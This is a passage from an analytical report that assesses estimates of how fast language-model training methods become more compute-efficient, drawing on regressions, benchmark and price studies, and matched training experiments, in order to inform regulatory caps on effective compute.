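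| Estimate a lowest achievable loss | 8.8 (4.2 to 18.7) | 5.4 (2.4 to 10.8), 90% |
| Allow for vocabulary size | 8.0 (4.0 to 17.1) | 5.5 (2.6 to 11.8), 90% |
| Count repeated training text in full | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 (0.9 to 22.0), 95% |
| Count repeated text with diminishing returns | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) | 3.4 (0.9 to 10.9), 95% |

The first three changes make little difference, but the definition of training data matters more. Many older models were trained on the same text repeatedly, in some cases 100 to 1,000 times, so a researcher has to decide whether to count repeats as new data. The last two rows also leave out the 90 to 100 models with no reported number of passes over the training data. When Ho and colleagues assumed a single pass for those models and counted repeats in full, the estimate fell to 1.7 months, with a 95% interval from −7.3 to 20.2. They argue against counting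 repeats in full because repeated text brings diminishing returns.

An even simpler equation, which uses total compute instead of separate terms for parameters and data, gave halving times of only one to five months. Ho and colleagues rejected it because it treats a model with one parameter and 10²⁴ tokens as equal to one with 10¹² parameters and 10¹² tokens. The rejection is reasonable, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

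### Compute and methods rose together

A regression can separate the effects of scale and better methods only if the two vary somewhat independently. In language models they mostly rose together, since physical compute doubled about every six months over the period and the newer models, with better methods, were usually also larger. An equation that underestimates the effect of scale on loss will therefore overestimate the improvement over time from better methods.

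Ho and colleagues estimated the exponent β at 0.04 from the published results, while controlled experiments, in which researchers vary the amount of data and keep the methods fixed, put it at about 0.37. This gap is a warning sign. Ho and colleagues attribute it to the range of their data, because scaling laws with quite different exponents look similar between about 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, suggests a different cause. The equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. In practice some are ahead, and developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. The amount of data in the regression may therefore be correlated with the quality of a developer's methods, which is not observed.

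The direction of the error depends on whether developers with better methods tend to use more data or less. If they use more, the regression attributes some of the methods' effect to data, so the estimate of β is too high and the estimate of progress is too low. If they use less, the errors are reversed. Whitfill finds both plausible. A company with a strong data-engineering team may well have good algorithms too, but a company already ahead because of its methods has less reason to pay for more data.

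To see how large the effect could be, Whitfill simulated results using the real dataset sizes and dates, with a true growth rate in data efficiency of 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and unobserved quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. A true doubling time of 18 months would therefore appear as 50 months in the first case and 9 in the second (own arithmetic). Whitfill warns against taking the exact sizes seriously, because they depend on how much developers are assumed to differ.

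The low exponent suggests a negative correlation. Dividing 0.37 by 0.04 gives Whitfill's "first-pass" estimate that the study overstates the rate of progress by a factor of about nine. With that correction, the preprint's halving time would rise from 8.4 months to more than six years (this report's calculation).

This comparison probably exaggerates the problem. The experimental exponent comes from a formula in which loss levels off at a minimum, E, whereas Ho and colleagues set E to zero. Over a limited range, a curve that levels off can look like one that keeps falling with a much smaller exponent. If omitting E shrinks the exponent and the time coefficient in the same proportion, the halving time stays the same, because it depends on their ratio. Adding a minimum to the equation did not change the result much, but the fitted minimum was close to zero, so this check could hardly show whether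 omitting E matters. Whitfill acknowledges that the exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection.

The objection is still serious because no confidence interval in the study accounts for this error. Bootstrapping draws repeatedly from the same published models, so every resample contains the same correlation between quality and scale. Whitfill recommends running experiments that assign compute or methods at random, or looking for cases where a developer's compute changed for reasons unrelated to its methods.

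### Tokenizers, test conditions and data quality

The losses came from many papers that did not all measure them in the same way. Random differences in measurement add noise, while a change in how papers measure loss over the years can look like algorithmic progress.

For example, a tokenizer that splits text into parts of words instead of whole words can lower perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) by about 30% in an otherwise unchanged model. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this change is equivalent to more than three years of progress (own arithmetic). Undoing some of the formatting in WikiText-103 can lower perplexity by a further 10%, as can changing how the evaluator moves through the test text.

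Ho and colleagues argue that evaluation practice did not change enough from year to year to explain a steady 10% annual improvement. This argument is convincing for gradual drift, but the switch to parts of words came as a single step around the time of the first GPT models. Ho and colleagues accept that this switch may exaggerate the improvement from then on. Adding vocabulary size to the equation, as in the table above, hardly changed the halving time. But papers that use the same test collection mostly use similar vocabularies, so the data contain little variation for testing the effect of vocabulary size.

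Context length, the amount of preceding text a model can use for each prediction, also grew. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. Whether to subtract this effect depends on the purpose of the estimate. A regulator would probably want to count it, because much of the growth in context length was possible only with better methods.

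Models also differed in how much of the test collections they had trained on, so for the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues sorted them into three groups. About 85% had trained on the part of a collection meant for training, about 2% had trained on none of it, and the remaining 13% or so had trained on the test text itself. Using only the largest group, they estimated a halving time of 5.7 months, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 12.6 months, so training on the collections doesn't seem to drive the result.

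Finally, the equation does not separate the effects of better algorithms and better data. In one experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set of fixed size lowered perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. By the study's measure, that is almost four years of progress (own arithmetic). A cap on effective compute should count better data, but part of this gain comes from training on text that resembles the test, so the model would improve less on other tasks.

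### The transformer and the models without it

The data include 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time, so Ho and colleagues could estimate how much the transformer contributed by itself. They multiplied the predicted loss of every transformer by the same constant, which they fitted by regression. In their preprint, the transformer lowered the loss by 4.6%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 7.0%.

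They then calculated how much more compute an older design would need for the same reduction. At 10²⁵ FLOP, they estimated 7.2 times as much, the figure mentioned earlier, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The interval is wide because the fitted curve is nearly flat, as in the Chinchilla example, so a modest error in the loss becomes a very large error in the multiplier.

The NeurIPS version puts the gain at 9.6 times, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. The gain also depends on the task. In translation, Hernandez and Brown found that a transformer matched an earlier model with 61 times less compute.

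The transformer was such a large innovation that the average rate might mostly reflect that single event. Ho and colleagues tested this by repeating the analysis without any transformers, which left roughly half the data. The estimated halving time was 8.8 months, close to the main result, but the 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months.

A negative halving time means that the compute needed to reach the same performance rises over time. At −12 months, it doubles each year. The negative values arise because newer models did worse than older ones of the same size in some of the resamples. The data in those resamples cannot establish that there was any progress, but nobody thinks that language-modelling methods actually got worse at this rate.

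The interval is also easy to misread. As progress slows, the halving time grows towards infinity, which means no progress, and slight decline then appears as a very large negative number. The range from −30.6 to 34.8 months therefore includes zero, which would mean infinitely fast progress, but excludes the case of no progress. Calculating the interval for the yearly rate and then converting it would have avoided this. The NeurIPS version has the same problem, with a 90% interval from −11.7 to 8.0 months.

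Ho and colleagues also tested whether the pace of progress changed by allowing one halving time before a given year and another after it. When the dividing line was the start of 2017, the year the transformer appeared, progress was much faster afterward. For other years from 2016 to 2020, the difference was usually small. They conclude that there is no strong evidence of a lasting acceleration, but add that their data could not have revealed a moderate one.

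### Later reassessments

From 2014 to 2023, the estimated rate compounds to an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues note that no pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale. They suggest that much of the apparent trend may come from growing compute, because some innovations save more compute in larger models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, relies on their experiments and calls the eight-month figure mostly an artifact of the method. If efficiency gains do depend on growing compute, a cap that slowed hardware growth would also slow those gains, and the historical rate would be too high for a regulated industry.

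Ho, the study's first author, accepted much of the criticism later that month in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and notes that published estimates for pretraining, including error bars, range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho still thinks a gain of several times a year is likely, partly because different approaches lead to that estimate.

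Ho's own best guess is that efficiency grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. This means a halving time of 3.6 months, with a range of 2.1 to 12 months (own arithmetic). The rate is much faster than the 2024 result, but it also includes gains in post-training, which the 2024 study left out.

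## Estimates from benchmark scores and prices

Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time leaves out post-training. Scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, do reflect it. For many released models, researchers know the benchmark scores and the price of running the model, and can estimate the training compute. Studies that infer efficiency gains from these data have central estimates that vary from about 3 to 60 times a year, partly because the studies don't all measure the same thing.

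### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. If the first model to reach a certain score took 10²⁵ FLOP and another model reaches it a year later with 10²⁴, catch-up progress was tenfold that year. Frontier progress is how much the most capable models improve because of better methods.

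Catch-up is easier to measure than frontier progress because researchers need only release dates, scores and compute estimates. To measure frontier progress, they have to extrapolate how the old methods would perform at a scale at which nobody has run them.

The two rates can differ substantially. A developer who is catching up can train on the leader's outputs and already knows that the goal is attainable. But if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, a modest improvement in methods there may match the gain from a large increase in compute.

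A cap on effective compute mainly concerns frontier progress, since it compares a new frontier model with what its predecessor's methods could have achieved. Catch-up would also count if a developer behind the frontier learned from the leaders' models and made a large jump over its own previous model.

Catch-up, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, matters more for laws with a fixed threshold of physical compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that this compute falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. To cover the same capability two years later, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²⁵ FLOP at the slowest rate and 3 × 10²² FLOP at the fastest (this report's calculation).

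### Joining benchmarks into one scale

A single benchmark is useful for only a year or two. On a hard mathematics test, early models all score zero, and on an easy test recent models all score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore joined many benchmarks into one scale, using this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above (own arithmetic).

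Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set D to 0 and α to 1 for WinoGrande, a commonsense reasoning test. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65. The ECI uses the same method with different units.

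The best models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To find out how much of this came from better methods, Ho and colleagues used a second equation:

C = k ln F + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate takes three steps:

1. They estimated k from families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability (own arithmetic).
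2. They subtracted k ln F from each model's capability to get b. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 units a year.
3. They calculated how much extra compute would have raised capability by the same amount. The answer is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year.

This estimate comes closer to measuring frontier progress than a catch-up estimate does, because it relies on a scaling curve and excludes models known to have learned from a larger model's outputs. But developers often don't disclose such training, so some models trained this way may remain in the data.

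Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a 4-fold gain per year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a 20-fold gain. A lower k raises the estimate both because compute explains less of the observed improvement, which leaves more to be attributed to better methods, and because each unit of improvement from methods is equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Across all three families and their 95% intervals, the estimated gain ranges from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50 per year.

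They also tried other methods:

| Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from three families, most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| k from three families, models with the best methods | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| k from all models, most capable models | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 (95%) |
| k from all models, models with the best methods | 3.5 | 2.6 to 4.8 (95%) |
| One regression on compute and date | 20 | 7 to 40 (95%) |
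| Direct comparison of similarly capable models | 10 (median) | 2 to 400 |

The estimates in the third and fourth rows are probably too low. Newer models have both more compute and better methods, so fitting a line through all models counts some of the gains from better methods as gains from compute. The two are also hard to separate in the fifth row's regression. So the narrower intervals in these rows are no more trustworthy than the wide one in the first row.

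All but the last row also assume that the gain is not scale-dependent, which Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to check.

### Catch-up at 16 to 60 times a year

Scher measured catch-up directly for models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a testing company's average of ten benchmarks, to measure capability and took compute estimates from Epoch AI. Scher set a series of score levels five points apart. At each level, Scher picked the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The slope of the line gives a yearly rate for that level.

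A weighted average of the slopes gives a 57-fold gain per year, which Scher rounds to 60. The median slope gives a 16-fold gain. These correspond to halving times of about two and three months.

The difference between the two figures comes largely from a few extreme levels. At 45 points, the compute requirement appears to fall by a factor of 30,000 a year. The line for that level starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a very large amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less. Scher acknowledges that methods did not improve tenfold in that week. Without the 45-point level, the weighted average falls from 57 to 25 (own arithmetic), so the median is the safer summary.

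Errors in the compute estimates also matter more here than in most methods. Each line follows the models with the lowest compute, so a single estimate that is much too low can set the trend. An early version of the analysis estimated that efficiency improved about 200-fold a year because the database had wrong figures for a couple of models.

Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Rosetta Stone study, objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were responsible for the result, since both were widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed them, which lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16. Shah withdrew the claim but still thought the drop was large for so few models. Shah also agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catch-up.

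Scher and Shah differed less in their forecasts than in their arguments. As of September 2025, the most efficient model to have reached 65 points on the index had used 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP would be enough, a 20-fold reduction, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. Shah predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 13-fold reduction, with an 80% interval of about 4-fold to 63-fold (own arithmetic). But Shah expected this measure to overstate progress in training efficiency.

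### What can inflate the catch-up rate

One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. Compute estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so DistilBERT looks like a 30-fold gain in efficiency. Distillation does save compute for a developer that is catching up, but it doesn't by itself let the leading developer surpass its own best model.

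Scher sees no reason to exclude distilled models from a catch-up estimate, because in practice developers will have stronger models to learn from. That is right for catch-up, but the leaders have no stronger models to learn from, so the estimate should not be used to set a cap on them.

A second reason is training aimed at the benchmarks. Developers have had more opportunity to do this with newer models, and test questions may also have leaked into those models' training data. Ho and colleagues looked for the effect by comparing scores on benchmarks that major developers report with scores on those they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, but the difference could be due to chance.

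Even a small bias matters for a cap, though. At the average k, 0.12 units corresponds to about a factor of 2 in effective compute, and a 4x cap corresponds to only 0.23 units (own arithmetic). If one model had this advantage and its predecessor did not, half the permitted growth on a logarithmic scale would be an artefact of the tests.

Third, recent models can write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which raises their scores without much extra training compute but makes them more expensive to run. Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one scored higher with 11 times less training compute, which supports a fast catch-up rate. But it wrote about seven times as much text during the tests. At Scher's preferred prices, the tests cost about $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one, an increase similar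 in size to the saving in training compute. Scher thinks this matters little for catastrophic risk, because a single dangerous task would usually cost little to run. Shah disagrees for tasks near the limit of what models can do economically.

Progress also varies between tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute. The limit was fitted to earlier models and tested on later ones. It remained accurate on four of six tasks, but later models kept exceeding it in mathematical reasoning. If methods had improved severalfold a year on every task, the limit should have risen on all six, unless scores were already near their ceiling. An average over benchmarks can therefore hide fast progress in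 one area and slow progress in another.

### What falling prices show

Researchers can also estimate efficiency from the price of running a model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. This gave the cost of running the whole benchmark, so a model with a low price per token did not look cheap if it needed many tokens.

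They then fitted a regression for each benchmark:

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × (transformed score) + β₂t

The coefficient β₂ measures how much the price changes each year for models with the same score. The main analysis included only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems.

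Prices also fall because chips get cheaper and because competition reduces profit margins. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can download and offer to customers, so margins should already be thin. The price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond with these models fell 4.6-fold a year. Dividing by 1.43 to account for hardware getting 30% cheaper each year leaves a factor of 3.2 (90% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.8). The same calculation for the mathematics problems gives 3.3 (1.4 to 7.9).

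The figure of about 3 depends on which models are included. When all open-weight models are included, the factor on GPQA Diamond is 0.85 (90% interval 0.43 to 1.7), which is consistent with no progress. Gundlach and colleagues argue that many models are designed for other goals, such as speed, and so do not show what is possible at the lowest price. The rate also depends on the score level. Before adjustment for hardware or competition, prices fell 31-fold a year for the best GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

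A more basic problem for a cap is that running costs can fall while training costs rise. As Tadepalli notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, developers can make a model cheaper to run by making it smaller and training it for longer. By one estimate, cutting running costs tenfold takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. The price would fall, which would look like progress in a price study, even though training had become less efficient.

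The price of a given level of performance fell, but the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. When Gundlach and colleagues held price constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast. A regulator who infers effective compute from benchmark scores would therefore need to compare models at the same running cost, or they would mistake gains from longer reasoning for more efficient training.

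### Similar rates with different causes

Three well-known estimates give similar halving times. The 2024 regression gives about eight months, Amodei's guess of 4 times a year implies six, and the price study implies seven and a half. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that this agreement is misleading because the three numbers describe different things.

The first two concern training, and the third concerns running costs. Byrnes attributes the regression's result mostly to scale-dependent gains, but accepts the price estimate and explains it mainly by distillation. On this account, small models keep improving because they are trained on the outputs of large models, which are also improving.

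One commenter replied that distillation should bring a single jump in efficiency rather than a continuing trend, because once every small model is distilled, small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes answered that the cost of a given level of performance can fall again with no change in the distillation technique. For example, if one developer distils an older model into 100 billion parameters and another distils a stronger, newer model into 40 billion, the two results may perform equally well. The commenter accepted this for models of a fixed size, but doubted that training on another model's reasoning should count as better data rather than a better algorithm.

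Byrnes also makes a rough check with nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to better use of the hardware and 8 to better data, though these are guesses chosen to fit the total. Removing the factor for cheaper hardware leaves a gain of about 100-fold, or 1.9 times a year (own arithmetic). That is far below Scher's catch-up rates, although GPT-2 was a much weaker model than most of those in Scher's data.

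Ho accepts much of this criticism but still treats the agreement as some evidence. Tadepalli goes further and treats the similar rates for training and running costs as confirming each other. Tadepalli gives the price estimate half the total weight and splits the rest among three training estimates. The combined estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5 (converted for this report from Tadepalli's logarithmic rates).

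Byrnes has the stronger case on what can be concluded from the agreement. The price study's interval is 1.5 to 6.8 times a year, and the 2024 regression's 90% interval is about 1.5 to 64 (own arithmetic), so their central values could easily have been close by chance. Combining them is reasonable for a rough forecast of general AI progress, but it doesn't make the training estimate more precise, because an error in measuring one quantity doesn't cancel an error in measuring another.

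Other publications use different parts of this range. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the sixfold estimate and fourfold growth in physical compute, which would multiply to 24 times a year (own arithmetic), but uses a "conservative" tenfold growth in effective compute. At the low end of the safety report's range, a developer with a 12-month generation and a 4x cap could double its hardware, while at the high end it would exceed the cap without adding any (own arithmetic).

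## Training experiments that compare old and new methods

The regressions and benchmark studies rely on models that developers trained for their own purposes, so methods, data and budgets all changed together. Researchers can avoid this by training models for the comparison, some with old methods and some with new ones, under the same conditions. These matched experiments give the cleanest measurements of an efficiency multiplier, but the public ones use a tiny fraction of the compute of a frontier model.

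### How a matched experiment works

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much compute a new model design saves. The experiment has four steps:

1. Train models of several sizes with the old design and again with the new one, using the same text, tokenizer and test.
2. Tune settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, separately for each design.
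3. For each design, fit a curve of loss against physical compute.
4. Choose a loss and read off how much compute each design needs to reach it. The ratio is the efficiency multiplier.

The fitted curves usually have this form:

L = E + K/C^γ

L is the loss, E the lowest achievable loss and C the physical compute, while K and γ come from the fit. Setting the losses of the two designs equal gives the multiplier M in terms of the new model's compute:

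M = constant × C^(γ_new/γ_old − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the multiplier is the same at every scale. If the new design has the larger exponent, its loss falls faster as compute grows, so the multiplier grows too and the gain is scale-dependent.

This approach removes the selection bias that Whitfill found in the regression, because the researcher chooses both the methods and the amount of compute. Using one tokenizer and one test also avoids the inconsistent measurements in published results.

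The approach comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of image classifiers. The best model they retrained, EfficientNet-b0, used 44 times less training compute than AlexNet because it needed 22 times fewer passes over the images and half as much compute per pass.

Even this simple comparison depended on training details. AlexNet was already within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30x. Hernandez and Brown also made the learning rate fall more smoothly during training, which often raised the measured efficiency of the newer models by a factor of 2 to 4 with no meaningful change in final accuracy.

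### Changing one component at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* applies the approach to language models. Gundlach and colleagues began with a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Component | Newer version compared with older | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range | Before each layer instead of after | 1.87 |
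| Optimizer, the rule for updating parameters | AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67 |
| Encoding of word order | Rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Activation function, applied inside each layer | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Three common schedules | Less than 1.05 |

Multiplying gains that were measured separately overstates the combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" transformer with older versions of the normalisation, word-order encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule. Based on the separate measurements, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would do worse there than in the original Model T because it doesn't fit the other parts, so the swap exaggerates how much engines have improved.

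A developer that tests its innovations separately and multiplies the results could therefore overstate its own multiplier, in this case by a factor of 2.7 (own arithmetic). The multiplier also depends on which curves researchers use to calculate it. Curves fitted to many models give the figure of 1.33, while the individual training curves give 2.7 for the same comparison.

### The growing advantage of the transformer

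Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the leading type of recurrent network before 2017. They trained transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of about 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. For each design, they tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes.

The exponent γ was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. With these exponents, the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in its compute (own arithmetic). Extrapolating to the compute typical of notable models in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77x.

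The Retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the later changes save about the same proportion of compute at every scale. They found the same for the switch from SGD to AdamW.

Gundlach and colleagues treat one other innovation as scale-dependent, the move from Kaplan scaling to Chinchilla scaling, which are older and newer rules for dividing compute between parameters and text. They calculated this gain from published formulas without training any models. Their equation gives a multiplier of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 7 at 10²³ and 46 at 10²⁵ (this report's arithmetic). Ho and colleagues estimated 2 to 4 times for the largest models of 2024. Gundlach and colleagues also note that nobody knows which rule many earlier developers followed.

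To compare their results with the historical record, they extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer with Kaplan scaling | 352 |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 |
| Innovations treated as independent of scale | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

The first two rows make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total works out to a gain of 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023, or a halving time of about 11 months (own arithmetic). The 2024 regression implies a 22,000-fold gain, which is 6.5 times the total here. Gundlach and colleagues suggest the gap could come from better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in their exponents.

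### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest transformer in these experiments took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure is an extrapolation by a factor of about 60,000 (own arithmetic). Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive that figure is by changing the gap between the transformer's and LSTM's exponents by 25% in each direction. With the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, within the range of their experiments, the total varied from 485 to 35,860.

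The published confidence intervals are far narrower. The 95% interval for each exponent is at most ±0.001, and an error of that size in the LSTM's exponent would change the extrapolated multiplier by a factor of only about 1.3 (own arithmetic). But these intervals cover only the scatter of points around the fitted curves. Gundlach and colleagues expect larger errors from tuning, the assumed lowest loss and the choice of data. The central estimate has also changed. The study's conference abstract gives a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure.

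Tuning is a particular concern for the LSTM because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They accept that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the exponents. They also chose learning rates using short trials on 5% of the usual amount of text, and the best rate for a short run may not be best for a full one.

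The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is fairly secure, because the gap widened within the range of scales at which both designs were tested. The size of the gain in 2023 is much less certain.

A gain of 485 to 35,860 times over eleven years averages 1.8 to 2.6 times a year (own arithmetic), but most of the gain comes from a single change of design.

### Yearly recipes and yearly data

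Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on training data and judged from earlier studies that better data contributed a gain of at most about 3x. Patel and Han measured the effect of data directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, which the Dwarkesh Podcast published in September 2026.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose a public training recipe and a public text dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered by a trained classifier. The researchers trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, all with the same tokenizer and context length.

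Because the models were trained on different data, the researchers couldn't fairly compare them by their loss on one dataset. They used average scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data increased efficiency 12.0x, and changing the recipe increased it 3.7x.

Converted to yearly gains, with ranges of one standard deviation, the results are:

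| What changed | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 1.24 | 1.19 to 1.29 |
| Data | 1.51 | 1.45 to 1.57 |
| Both together | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |

Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But the compute multipliers can't simply be multiplied together. That would give a total gain of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44x, whereas the joint estimate of 1.57x a year comes to only 15x over six years (own arithmetic). One possible reason is that an extra point on the tests can take different amounts of compute at different levels. The joint estimate is the better measure of total progress because it comes from comparing complete old and new methods directly.

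Over the full six years, the joint figure has an error factor of about 1.4 and a 95% interval of roughly 8x to 27x (this report's calculation). Patel and Han expect the real uncertainty in the recipe multipliers to be larger than their error bars, because they could tune only the most important settings. They trained at least three models from different random starts for each point on the scaling curves, but only one for each combination of recipe and data in the full grid.

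Some results show how noisy the tests are. The GPT-NeoX recipe beat GPT-2's at the four smaller budgets but did worse at 10¹⁹ FLOP, even though its pretraining loss was lower. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, scored below those trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because the tests consist of ordinary English prose, so training on specialised text does little to raise scores. The datasets would probably have ranked differently on coding tests.

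The joint gain of 1.57 times a year corresponds to a halving time of about 18 months (own arithmetic), more than twice the regression estimate of eight months. Patel and Han give several reasons why they found slower progress. They left out improvements in tokenizers and most new sources of data, including synthetic text, and their choice of recipes may not represent the best of each year. Their models are also too small to benefit from innovations that matter mainly for large models or long contexts.

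They doubt that the split between data and recipes would hold at the frontier. A small model has little capacity, so poor text wastes much of it, while a large model may learn more from a bigger, less selective collection. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and repeating that text many times can make the model worse. Many recipe changes keep large training runs stable, so they bring little benefit at 10¹⁹ FLOP but may be essential at 10²⁵.

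### One new method, several correct multipliers

Davidson uses an invented example to explain efficiency gains that depend on scale. It compares mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, with dense models, which use all of them. In the example, the mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as the dense one at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP.

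If the multiplier rises steadily between those points on a logarithmic scale, it is 1.8 at 10²² FLOP and 3.1 at 10²⁴ (own arithmetic). All of these figures are correct for the same design. Under a 4x cap, a developer switching to that design at 10²⁵ FLOP could not add any hardware, but based on a test at 10²² FLOP, it would appear to have room to more than double its hardware.

Published estimates of the gain from mixture-of-experts models differ even more. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) predicts a gain of over 7x at 10²² FLOP for a design that activates about 3% of the model at a time. The researchers fitted their formula to designs with gains below 6x, and it correctly predicted the larger gains of designs they had held back. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites another study that estimates a 20x gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues assumed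 a constant 2x gain and counted mixture-of-experts among the innovations that don't depend on scale, so they may have understated the share of efficiency gains that depends on scale.

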